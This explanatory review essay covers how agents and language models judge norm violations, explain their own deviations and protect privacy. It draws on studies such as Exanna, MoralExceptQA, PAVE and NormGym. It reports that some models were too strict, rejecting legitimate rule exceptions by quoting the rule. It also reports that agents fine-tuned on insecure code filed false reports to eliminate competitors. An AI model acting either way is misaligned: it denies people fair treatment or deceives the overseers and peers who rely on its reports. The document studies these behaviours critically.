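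An agent explaining Alice's behaviour would also need to know what her father wants. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, an assistant that people can instruct in ordinary language, for example with "You must share my likes about AI." Her father could tell such an agent that nobody at Alice's office may hear about his health.

Privacy norms can also shift as people explain themselves. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents built on language models became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after they saw other agents disclose theirs. If something similar happens in Alice's team, a few frank explanations could lead people to expect medical details from anyone who takes a call, and a colleague who says only "it's personal" would start to look evasive.

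### Putting numbers on values

Singh and Singh count a person's values among the grounds for breaking a norm. To use values in this way, an agent has to represent them. Tzeng and colleagues give each value a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights in any one context add up to 1. If v<sub>i</sub> is the weight of value i and r<sub>i</sub> is what an action is worth for that value alone, the payoff of the action is

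f = v<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + …

In their example, a person gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. Suppose her office asks staff to show a virus test at the door, and that showing it is worth 1 for health and −1 for privacy, while refusing is worth the opposite.

| | Pandemic (health 0.6, privacy 0.4) | Normal times (health 0.4, privacy 0.6) |
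|---|---|---|
| Show the test | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Refuse | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 |

She shows the test in a pandemic and refuses otherwise, although her payoffs for each value are the same in both cases. The weights act as an exchange rate, so in the pandemic she would give up to 1.5 units of privacy for one unit of health (0.6/0.4 = 1.5). But somebody has to decide how large a unit of privacy is, and doubling the privacy payoffs has the same effect on that rate as halving the health payoffs.

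A weighted sum of one person's values also leaves out the values of Alice's father. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) design agents that weigh the values of everyone an action affects. For each value, an agent works out how far an action falls short of the best available one, as a fraction of the gap between best and worst, and multiplies this by the value's weight. The sum of these weighted shortfalls is S, and the largest is R. The agent then rescales S and R to run from 0 for the best action to 1 for the worst, and normally picks the action with the lowest combination of the two, called Q. Including R makes the agent less likely to choose an action that sacrifices one person for everyone else's convenience.

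The table applies this method to Alice with invented numbers. Her colleagues' acceptance has a weight of 2, her father's privacy has a weight of 3, and S and R count equally.

| What Alice says | Acceptance (0 to 1) | Father's privacy (0 to 1) | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My father has had a stroke." | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "It was an urgent family matter." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
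| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.54 |

The vague explanation is the best choice because it gains most of the acceptance that a fuller one would, with little harm to her father. If vague explanations rarely satisfied her colleagues, another choice could be better.

Elessar gives the example of a student whose phone shares his location. When the student meets an uncle who values privacy, the agent tells only the student's mother where they are, although the student would have enjoyed telling everyone. In simulations based on a survey of 58 university students, Elessar's method improved both the average experience across users and the experience of the worst-off user.

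### Explaining a choice by what the agent values

Values can also supply the content of an explanation. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) imagine a robot that orders meals for an elderly person. They score each of the robot's plans by its effect on four values. A frozen meal, for instance, adds 10 each to the user's desire and health, adds 15 to sustainability, and subtracts 7 from wealth. The robot serves a frozen meal when the four values are equally important, and toast when saving money matters most. In this model, a value becomes more pressing the further it falls below its target, so a person who has gone without treats for weeks may get pizza.

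Cranefield and colleagues expected that values would make such a robot easier to understand, since a few stable values can account for many different decisions. They left the explanations themselves to later work. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) takes up that task using the example of Jo, a visiting academic. He can use a staff card to get bad coffee from a kitchen, get good coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy very good but expensive coffee from a shop.

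Their program explains Jo's choice by stating the condition that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and why he preferred it to the remaining options. If Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is that he had money, that Ann was out, and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's in this situation. Statements of the last kind are "valuings", which express a liking for an action or its result.

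In the first user study, 109 people ranked five explanations of what Jo did. They preferred explanations that combined valuings with facts, or that gave specific valuings such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", to explanations that gave only facts. In two of the three groups, they also preferred valuings with facts to specific valuings alone. The bare claim that this was the best possible coffee was a good explanation when Jo had gone to the shop, but did worse otherwise. In a second study, about a software assistant, including a valuing was the strongest predictor of a high ranking. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

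When Alice says "My father was calling", she states a fact. If she adds "I didn't want to leave him alone with it", she also tells her colleagues what she values, and these results suggest that they would most like an explanation with both. But Jo broke no norm by getting coffee, and people who rank an explanation highly may still scowl at the person who gives it.

More detail can also do harm. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations that answer "Why did you do this instead of that?" and leave out anything irrelevant to the difference. When asked why it fetched its own staff card, an agent gives six reasons. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, it gives two: it had a card, and it preferred using its own.

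Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. People given short, contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those given full ones (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, out of 5). Neither kind clearly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated, but did not test this.

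Alice can use contrast to decide what to leave out. If her colleagues wonder why she didn't let the phone ring, they need to know that the call was urgent. If her manager wonders why she didn't take it in the corridor, mentioning her father's illness hardly helps, and she would do better to say that she was afraid of missing the call. Guessing which alternative the listener has in mind is difficult, though. Participants preferred the full explanation in one pancake scenario, perhaps because the short one compared the robot's action with an alternative they hadn't considered.

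### How Exanna builds and tests a reason

Tzeng and colleagues combine these ideas in Exanna, a design for agents that fit their reasons to the values of both parties. Bella, for example, gets eczema from masks and goes without one at work. Since she and her colleague both value health, she can explain that there is no risk of infection at the office without mentioning her eczema.

An Exanna agent builds this reason, or rationale, in four steps:

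1. It finds all the rules it has learned that fit the situation and recommend what it did. One might be "if there is no risk, I prefer not to wear a mask and I am with a colleague, don't wear one".
2. It collects the conditions of these rules into a draft.
3. It removes every private fact that is unrelated to its own values and the observer's.
4. It sends what is left.

The simulation has two values, health and freedom. The risk of infection relates to health, while a preference for or against masks relates to freedom. The third step therefore has these results:

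| Values of the two agents | Infection risk | Preference about masks |
|---|---|---|
| Both health | Stated | Removed |
| Both freedom | Removed | Stated |
| One of each | Stated | Stated |

Bella's eczema stays private only because the program records her preference but not the eczema itself. If the program listed eczema as a health condition, the same rule would reveal it to the colleagues who care about health.

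The observer adds the facts in the rationale to its own beliefs and works out what it would do in that situation. In the published procedure, it finds the best action under each rule that applies and accepts the rationale if any of those actions matches what the actor did. It doesn't check whether the facts are true.

Half of the 200 simulated agents care only about health and half only about freedom. At each step, an agent goes to a home, an office, a party, a park or a hospital, where it has an even chance of interacting with another agent. Tzeng and colleagues ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps. Agents in the Share-All society reveal everything, those in the Share-Rules society send their rules untrimmed, and those in the third society use Exanna.

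| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Privacy: share of private facts withheld | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Flexibility: how far agents depart from their own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The privacy result follows almost directly from the design and doesn't require the agents to learn anything. If risk and preference are the only private facts, a pair with the same value withholds one of the two and a mixed pair withholds neither. About half of all pairs share a value, so the average share of private facts withheld is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the reported figure.

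Nissenbaum would also object to the measure, which counts every withheld fact as a gain and treats all private facts alike. Exanna accounts for the listener's values but not the listener's role. It would withhold a patient's health information from a doctor if both valued freedom, but reveal it to a stranger who valued health. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and propose that later agents weigh the harm of each disclosure and share sensitive facts only with people such as healthcare providers.

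### Persuading or giving in?

Exanna's agents withheld more information and still did slightly better, which suggests the extra facts weren't needed. It is less clear that the reasons persuaded anyone, since acceptance rose by only two percentage points. The paper calls this a large effect, but the effect sizes it lists for acceptance, 1.80 and 3.11, are identical to those for social experience. This looks like a copying error, because the rounded acceptance figures suggest values of about 1 and 2. Even these are large mainly because results barely differed between repeated runs.

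Tzeng and colleagues report that Exanna agents at first received more negative sanctions than agents in the other societies, and then learned to depart from their own goals. Observers rejected the reason an agent like Bella gave for going unmasked, and she later wore a mask. Agents also give reasons for wearing masks, which a health-minded observer readily accepts. Acceptance can therefore rise because actors comply, even if no observer becomes more willing to accept going unmasked.

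The payoffs fit this interpretation. Actors who value freedom did slightly worse under Exanna (0.94, compared with 0.96 in both other societies), while those who value health stayed at 0.63. The improvement was in the observers' payoffs, which were 0.02 among health-minded agents, compared with −0.05 and −0.07 in the other societies, and −0.28 among freedom-loving agents, compared with −0.38 and −0.36. Conceding can be a good outcome, and people often do it, but it would be a mistake to credit the wording of the reason with a gain that came from wearing the mask. However, flexibility was not reliably higher in the Exanna society than in the Share-All society (p = 0.08), so conceding may not explain the whole difference.

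To separate the two, a study could record what agents do in one society, replay the same actions with each kind of rationale, and count how many observers accept them. The actors could not give in, so any difference in acceptance would come from the rationales. Another version could remove as many private facts as Exanna does, but choose them at random. If it did as well as Exanna, the benefit would come from brevity rather than from matching values.

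The agents also have the advantage of knowing one another's values. Alice has to guess what her manager cares about, and may guess wrong. Language models don't yet offer an easy solution. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of tests in which agents negotiate while holding private information, the agents struggled to adjust what they shared to the motives of others, even when disclosure carried an explicit penalty.

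Each agent in the main simulation holds a single value, so a good reason cannot settle a conflict between an agent's own values. In the version with mixed values, every agent gave its main value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Social experience was still higher with Exanna (0.65, against 0.53 and 0.52), but the gain in acceptance over Share-All was no longer reliable. Privacy stayed at 0.25. Because every agent now held both values, the rule as written would have removed nothing, so the program presumably looks only at each agent's main value.

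### When a fitted reason misleads

Bella tells the truth when she says there is no risk in the office. Whether she misleads her colleague depends on whether she would have worn a mask had there been a risk. If she would have, she has given a real reason and merely left out another. If her eczema is so bad that she would have gone without one anyway, her colleague now falsely expects her to wear a mask when infections rise. In that case, in the terms Singh and Singh take from Habermas, the objective claim holds but the subjective one fails.

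Exanna offers some protection, because it draws its reasons from rules that recommended the action. But it doesn't check that the facts it keeps would have been enough without those it removes. Bella's full rule is not to wear a mask when there is no risk, she is with a colleague and she prefers not to wear one. Without her preference, the explanation becomes a broader rule than the one she follows, that nobody needs a mask among colleagues when there is no risk.

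How much an explanation reveals affects what others learn about the norm. If Alice says that her father might need an ambulance, Ben learns about an exception for medical emergencies. If she says only that she had to take the call, he may conclude that people can answer calls whenever they feel they have to. The more she protects her father's privacy, the vaguer the exception her colleagues learn. She can avoid some of this by saying "It was a medical emergency," which limits the exception without identifying her father.

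Fitting reasons to listeners also works better one listener at a time. Alice might tell a colleague with elderly parents about her father, and tell her manager that she didn't want the phone to keep ringing and disturb the client. Both could be true, but if the manager later hears the other explanation, he may wonder which was her real reason, and she gave neither reason to everyone she had disturbed. In a meeting, they all hear the same explanation. An agent that followed Exanna's rule would have to include every fact that mattered to at least one of them, so it would reveal more private information to a larger and more varied audience.

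The white lie about the son in drug rehabilitation, which the designers of Poros propose to study, goes further. The father's colleagues reach roughly the right verdict, since he does have a serious family matter to deal with, without learning something about the son that is none of their business. Some people would think this lie kinder than the truth. It still fails the test of truth, and an agent that tells such lies whenever it expects a good result gives its listeners less reason to believe its true explanations.

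Usually the father doesn't need to lie. He can say "My son is unwell and I have to be reachable", which is true on a generous reading of "unwell" and reveals little. He will be most tempted to lie when a vague answer would itself reveal something, for instance because colleagues already suspect a drug problem and would notice that he avoids naming the illness.

Vague reasons are also harder to check, so the sceptic's complaint applies again. Listeners can't tell an honest speaker who says only "a family matter" from a liar who says the same. One solution is for Alice to tell someone in the personnel department about her father, with his permission, and for that person to confirm to her team that she may need to take urgent calls. Her colleagues would then have good reason to believe her without learning who was ill or what was wrong.

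## What an artificial agent needs to judge a deviation in context

Alice's colleagues scowled, listened to her and stopped scowling, all within a few seconds. A machine would need several separate abilities to do the same. Suppose the team puts a software agent in charge of keeping its meetings quiet. The agent can see and hear the room and send people private reminders.

| Ability | What it involves when Alice's phone rings |
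|---|---|
| Recognise the norm in force | Nobody has written the rule down, so the agent has to infer it from silent phones and past scowls |
| Notice the deviation | It has to tell that she answered the call and did not just silence the phone |
| Ask for hidden context, or take it in | It asks her who was calling, or listens when she says |
| Check the context | It considers whether to believe her, for instance because she had warned the team that morning |
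| Find competing norms and the values behind the act | It recognises that people should help sick parents, and that her father's safety matters to her |
| Choose a sanction | It sends her a reminder, says nothing or wishes her father well |
| Revise its own norm | It adds an exception for urgent calls and applies it when Ben's phone rings |
| Explain its own deviations | It interrupts a meeting because a visitor has collapsed at reception, and says so |

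An agent can lack some of these abilities and still appear to do its job. For example, one that reminds everyone who answers a phone of the rule will keep meetings quiet but treat Alice unfairly. Believing every explanation would be fair to her, but it would also let people take calls by lying.

In the simulations of ringing phones, the rule-learning agents received each other's reasons as lists of rules or facts that were always true. Exanna agents used a fixed procedure to explain their own deviations. Large language models can take Alice's own words as input, and researchers have begun to test how well these models handle norms.

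### Exceptions to rules: a test from 2022

*When to Make Exceptions*, which included the queue study with rotten apples, turned such cases into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models. The test has 148 short stories about three rules. Of these, 66 are about not cutting in line and 54 are about not interfering with other people's property. In the property stories, a stranger offers a man named Hank up to a million dollars, or threatens to kill his son, to make him damage his neighbour's property. The other 28 stories are about an invented rule that bans "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp, either because the splashes ruin children's art or because the noise distracts the artists.

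A model has to say whether breaking the rule is acceptable, and the right answer is the one most people gave.

| Rule | Case | Share of people who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours goes to the front | 5% |
| Queue | A diabetic who urgently needs sugar goes to the front | 88% |
| Property | Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Property | Hank paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son's life | 87% |
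| Cannonballing, banned because of splashes | A small child makes a big splash but no noise | 32% |
| Cannonballing, banned because of noise | A child jumps in to escape a bee | 70% |

The models of 2022 did little better than chance. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and count both kinds of answer, so a model that always answers that the act is not allowed scores badly. InstructGPT was a general language model, while Delphi++ had been trained on more than a million moral judgements. MoralCoT, the researchers' own method, prompted InstructGPT with questions about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict.

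| Method | F1 | Correct answers | Share of errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49 | 49% | 40% |
| Always "not acceptable" | 46 | 61% | 100% |
| InstructGPT | 54 | 64% | 99% |
| Delphi++ | 58 | 62% | 77% |
| MoralCoT | 64 | 66% | 67% |

Nearly all of MoralCoT's improvement came from the queue stories, where the F1 score rose from 42 to 62. On the property stories, it scored 70.7, compared with 70.6 for always answering no. On the invented rule, which no model could have been trained on, it scored 54, compared with 48 for random guessing.

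InstructGPT's explanations suggest why it was so strict. 79% of them quoted the rule and did not take the new circumstances into account. The model did worse than random guessing when asked whether an act went against the purpose of a rule. It also called a girl disrespectful when she cut in line to say thank you. Such a model would probably have responded to Alice's case by stating that people may not answer phones in meetings.

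These results describe models that have long been replaced. A more recent study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), gave 22 models a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. In the basic versions of the scenarios, 19 of them leaned towards following it, and newer releases from most companies did so more strongly than older ones. Adding context about consequences, emotions or relationships shifted most models towards breaking the rule. Alice's father would count as context of this kind.

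To judge Alice fairly, a model has to respond to relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. If any sympathetic detail makes rule-breaking look better to it, the model is no more discerning than the people at the photocopier who accepted an empty reason. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) offers a useful control by placing an irrelevant sentence before each of 1,367 moral scenarios and comparing the model's choices with and without it.

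*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models agree with average human preferences in one well-known set of dilemmas, but give the preferred answer almost every time where people are divided. About six people in ten let a traveller with 20 minutes to spare go to the front of the line. A model that approved every time would match the majority and get full marks on MoralExceptQA, but it would not warn the traveller that some people are likely to object.

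*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which uses MoralExceptQA among other tests, found that models' moral judgements differ substantially between languages. Translation does not fully explain the differences, because they remained on a test whose cases people had written and judged separately in each language. An agent in an international team might therefore accept Alice's explanation in English and reject it in another language.

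### Recognising norms in stories and pictures

A meeting-room agent would have to recognise the norm and the violation from what it sees, before anyone describes them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested this with five models that accept text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The tests used 30 short stories and a four-panel comic strip of each.

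The stories cover knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being punctual and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm appears in six versions. In two, someone follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who failed to object. This involves a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. An example in Alice's office would be her manager getting cross with her colleagues for not scowling.

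For each story, the models had to name the norm and the person it binds, then answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone scolded the offender. Chowdhury and Debnath agreed on the right answers. Two outsiders, who each checked the stories for one norm, gave the same answer at least 95% of the time.

The models averaged 95% on the text and 84% on the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 3 wrong answers out of 240 on the text and 18 on the comic strips. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 77%.

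Judging by how the six versions differ, "no" is the right answer to 25 of the 36 combinations of version and yes-or-no question. A program that always answered no would get 69% of these questions right, so the weaker results on the comic strips are less impressive than they look. The metanorm story has the most "yes" answers and was also the hardest for the models, with a median accuracy of 75%, compared with 96% on the other stories about violations.

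Models shown the comic strips sometimes missed the praise or seemed to lose track of the order of events. A few of the drawings could also be read differently, for instance as showing a norm about speaking politely, and a scowl in a meeting could be at least as ambiguous.

The study shows that even fairly old models can usually name a familiar norm and identify who broke it. But nobody in the stories gives an excuse or justification, so the study does not show whether the models would change their answers if someone did.

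### Deciding when to break a rule

*PAVE* is about agents that have to decide whether to break a rule themselves. It simulates people in a small town with traffic lights, one-way streets and a café. A language model makes each person's decisions in four steps, perception, assessment, verdict and emulation, which give the design its name:

1. The person takes in the scene. This includes whether a police officer is in sight, what the people nearby are doing, and any hazards, each with a distance and a severity.
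2. The model gives five scores from 1 to 100. Two follow Bicchieri's definition of a norm: how many people nearby are obeying the rule, and how strongly others think one ought to obey it. The next two are the risk of getting caught and the benefit of breaking the rule. The last is legitimacy.
3. The model compares the legitimacy score, ℓ, with a threshold, τ, that depends on the person's character. If ℓ is below τ, the person must obey, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, the model considers the other four scores and decides.
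4. The person acts, breaking no more rules than necessary. People nearby receive a short description of what happened, which affects their own estimate of how many people obey.

The legitimacy score is high only if obeying the rule would cause real harm, the violation is the smallest one that would prevent that harm, and no permitted action would prevent it equally well.

One of the characters is Carlos Cooper, a careful scientist with a threshold of 65. While he chats in the café, his legitimacy score for breaking a traffic rule is 8. When a fire starts two squares away on the map, the score rises to 91, and he escapes by crossing on red and going the wrong way along a one-way street. Once he is fifteen squares from the fire, the score has fallen to 42 and he obeys the rules again. The other characters' thresholds range from 40, for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement, to 75,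 for a retired teacher who respects rules.

Alice's call might meet the first criterion, because her father could come to harm if nobody answered. A short call is also a small violation. But she could have taken the phone into the corridor, so the call probably fails the third criterion. A PAVE agent in her position would have left the room before answering.

The researchers tested the design in three scenes, running each scene five times with ten simulated people. In the first, people escape from a fire in the café. In the second, traffic officers along the route tell them to hold back. In the third, people who are late for a meeting see others jaywalk. The table compares PAVE with a version that has no legitimacy threshold and with an earlier, general design for simulated people. All three used GPT-4o.

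| How often people… | PAVE | No threshold | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke traffic rules to escape the fire | 81% | not given | 12% |
| broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| obeyed an officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| jaywalked when late, after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |

People with PAVE started obeying the rules again about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire, and the next day they broke the rules no more than usual. The three other language models showed the same pattern, though GPT-4o-mini was less reliable. Thirty human raters found PAVE's steps more plausible than the earlier design's (5.8 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale).

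These results are less informative than they seem, because the instructions to the model contain much of the answer. They include worked examples in which a nearby fire scores 92 for legitimacy and time pressure scores 12, and the test scenes also involve a nearby fire and people who are late. The instructions even forbid someone escaping a fire from taking a parked bicycle, and an unattended bicycle is one of the temptations in the fire scene. The tests show that a language model can apply such guidance consistently, but not that it would recognise a legitimate exception without the guidance.

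The earlier design is also a weak baseline. It rates events by how socially remarkable they are, so a fire averaged only 29 out of 100 for importance, compared with a severity of 87 in PAVE. Some of its characters queued at the red light during the café fire. It would be more useful to compare PAVE with the same language model asked directly whether to cross.

In the scene with the officers, the study counts it as a success when people obey an officer even though, by their own legitimacy score, they could run. But whether they should obey presumably depends on the officer's reason for holding them back. He might know that the next street is on fire too, or he might just be enforcing the traffic rules.

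PAVE also doesn't show observers the explanation for a violation. The model writes a justification for every decision, and in 94% of the violations during the fire, the justification named the rule being broken. The program stores this text in the person's own memory but leaves it out of the description that people nearby receive. They see someone crossing on red and conclude that fewer people are obeying, just as Ben might after an unexplained phone call. Researchers could send the justification to observers in half of the runs and test whether those observers keep a higher estimate of how many people obey.

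### Learning a norm that nobody states

Language models' training data contains a great deal about queues, traffic lights and phones in meetings, but it can't cover the habits of a particular team. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on 50 arbitrary, made-up norms. A newcomer enters a grid that represents a place such as a café or a clothes shop, where a hidden norm applies to it and to five to nine other agents. At least one of the others breaks the norm while the newcomer is learning. The newcomer also has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm, but a red cross appears on any agent that does, and the newcomer loses points if it gets one.

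The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and keep a written guess about the norm. It then does new errands using its final guess, with no further learning. A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the errands without breaking the norm. The table shows the results for trials in the place where it learned the norm.

| What the norm governs | Number of norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human |
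|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an agent may go, such as which door it may leave by | 12 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| How or when it may move, such as only on certain turns | 11 | 48.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| How it must stand relative to others, such as in a zigzag queue | 16 | 66.7% | 20.8% | 88% |
| Who may use a shared resource, such as which group may take a seat | 11 | 30.3% | 48.5% | 67% |
| All norms | 50 | 55.3% | 44.0% | 88% |

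Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%, and smaller open models scored almost nothing. In new places under the same norm, Opus 5's score dropped only slightly, to 51.3%. Opus 5 completed nearly 96% of the errands, so the errands themselves were not the problem. Following a norm was not the problem either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it what the norm was.

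The comparison with people is less clear, because the table gives the best human result for each norm and a typical person may well have done worse. Fifty participants each played under two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm.

The models' guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. The human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The models' guesses stopped improving after about 50 steps, although they kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions.

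In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without receiving a sanction, but it revised this belief only when it received one for a move of its own.

This weakness matters for anyone who has to learn from Alice's call. When she answers and nobody objects, that is evidence that the rule has an exception. An agent that learns little from other people's unsanctioned behavior would miss it. Ben's agent might learn whether urgent calls are allowed only by answering his mother's call and seeing if people scowl.

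Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on similar ones it had not seen. The most effective training combined choosing permitted actions with judging the actions of others, and it raised the model's success rate from 0% to 13.7%. Even with this training, the model barely changed its guesses after watching other agents.

### Judging without context

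*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* concerns the choice of a sanction. In its simulations, language-model agents compete to advertise products, answer questions for users or catch fish in a shared lake, and they can get one another banned by reporting violations. The reference judge, which labels violations for the researchers, would find Alice guilty because it is instructed to ignore the wider context. A cheaper judge, which checks reports during the simulation, follows the same instruction.

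This makes both judges hard to fool with an invented excuse, which many agents in the simulations would probably try. Half of the agents are bad actors, including some models whose only special training was on bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to reporting. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, these models filed many false reports, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they wanted to get rid of competitors. When every report led to removal in these two settings, honest agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

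A narrow question also makes the verdicts easier to check. A more expensive judge using detailed criteria agreed with the reference judge on 81–89% of agents. When they disagreed, the reference judge had usually missed a violation.

The instruction disadvantages agents that have good reasons for breaking a norm. The judge can apply an exception written into the norm, such as "no phones unless the call is urgent", but it must ignore unstated norms, so it cannot conclude that a sick father comes before a meeting. The procedure is also one-sided, because the cheaper judge reads the accuser's reason but the accused cannot give its own before the decision. Phillips and Ali were at least able to state their reasons, and they won in court because officials had not dealt properly with those reasons.

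The loss may be small in these simulations, because there are few good reasons to post a deceptive advertisement. It would be larger in traffic, where a car may be carrying someone to hospital. The simulations include no such emergencies, so they can't show how many justified violators the judge would condemn. The judge would also be unable to distinguish Slavkovik and colleagues' types of disobedience, and would give the same verdict to a protester and a troll who post the same banned picture.

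The most consistent system in the study gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. If v of its reports have proved true and f have proved false, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily a false report counts. Every agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report cuts this to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6, while one true report raises it only to 3/4. Reports from agents with a low reputation are less likely to trigger a check. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

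The same formula could apply to explanations. The judge would give the benefit of the doubt to agents whose earlier excuses had proved true, but not to those caught lying. This would let the judge consider context without believing everyone, though somebody would still have to find out which excuses were true.

### Checking a claim and revising a norm

None of these tests requires a model to check what an actor claims. In MoralExceptQA, the diabetic does need sugar, and in PAVE, the fire is real. The model also can't ask the actor for a missing fact. Alice's colleagues may have to ask her before they learn anything, and then decide how much to trust her answer without demanding her father's medical records.

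NormGym could be extended to cover both abilities. The other agents would sometimes break the norm and give a reason, which would be false in a known share of cases. The newcomer could use a few steps to ask a question or look for evidence before deciding whether to impose a sanction. Its score would depend on how many liars it caught, how many honest agents it spared and how many steps it used.

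The tests also do not cover how a model revises its own norm after it accepts an explanation. NormGym comes closest, but its hidden norm never changes, so the newcomer only has to discover it. A simple test of revision would start with a model that knows the meeting rule and accepts Alice's explanation. In later meetings, Ben would get two phone calls, an urgent one from his mother and one from a friend who wants to chat. If the model objects to both calls, it has excused Alice without changing the rule. If it objects to neither, it has dropped the rule. If it objects only to the friend's call, it has learned an exception for urgent calls.

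PAVE's justifications show that a model can produce reasons for its own deviations, and human raters rated the quality of these reasons 5.7 out of 7. But no simulated observer reads them and decides whether to impose a sanction, so the tests do not show whether the reasons would persuade anyone.

The NormGym results give conflicting hints about how a model would do on the test with Ben's phone. GPT-5.6 Sol learned little from seeing others go unsanctioned, which suggests that it would miss an exception if Alice's colleagues merely stayed quiet. But it did well once someone had stated the norm, and Alice's explanation states part of the exception. A good test would therefore include a version in which she says nothing and nobody objects, to measure how much the model learns from her explanation and how much from her colleagues' silence.
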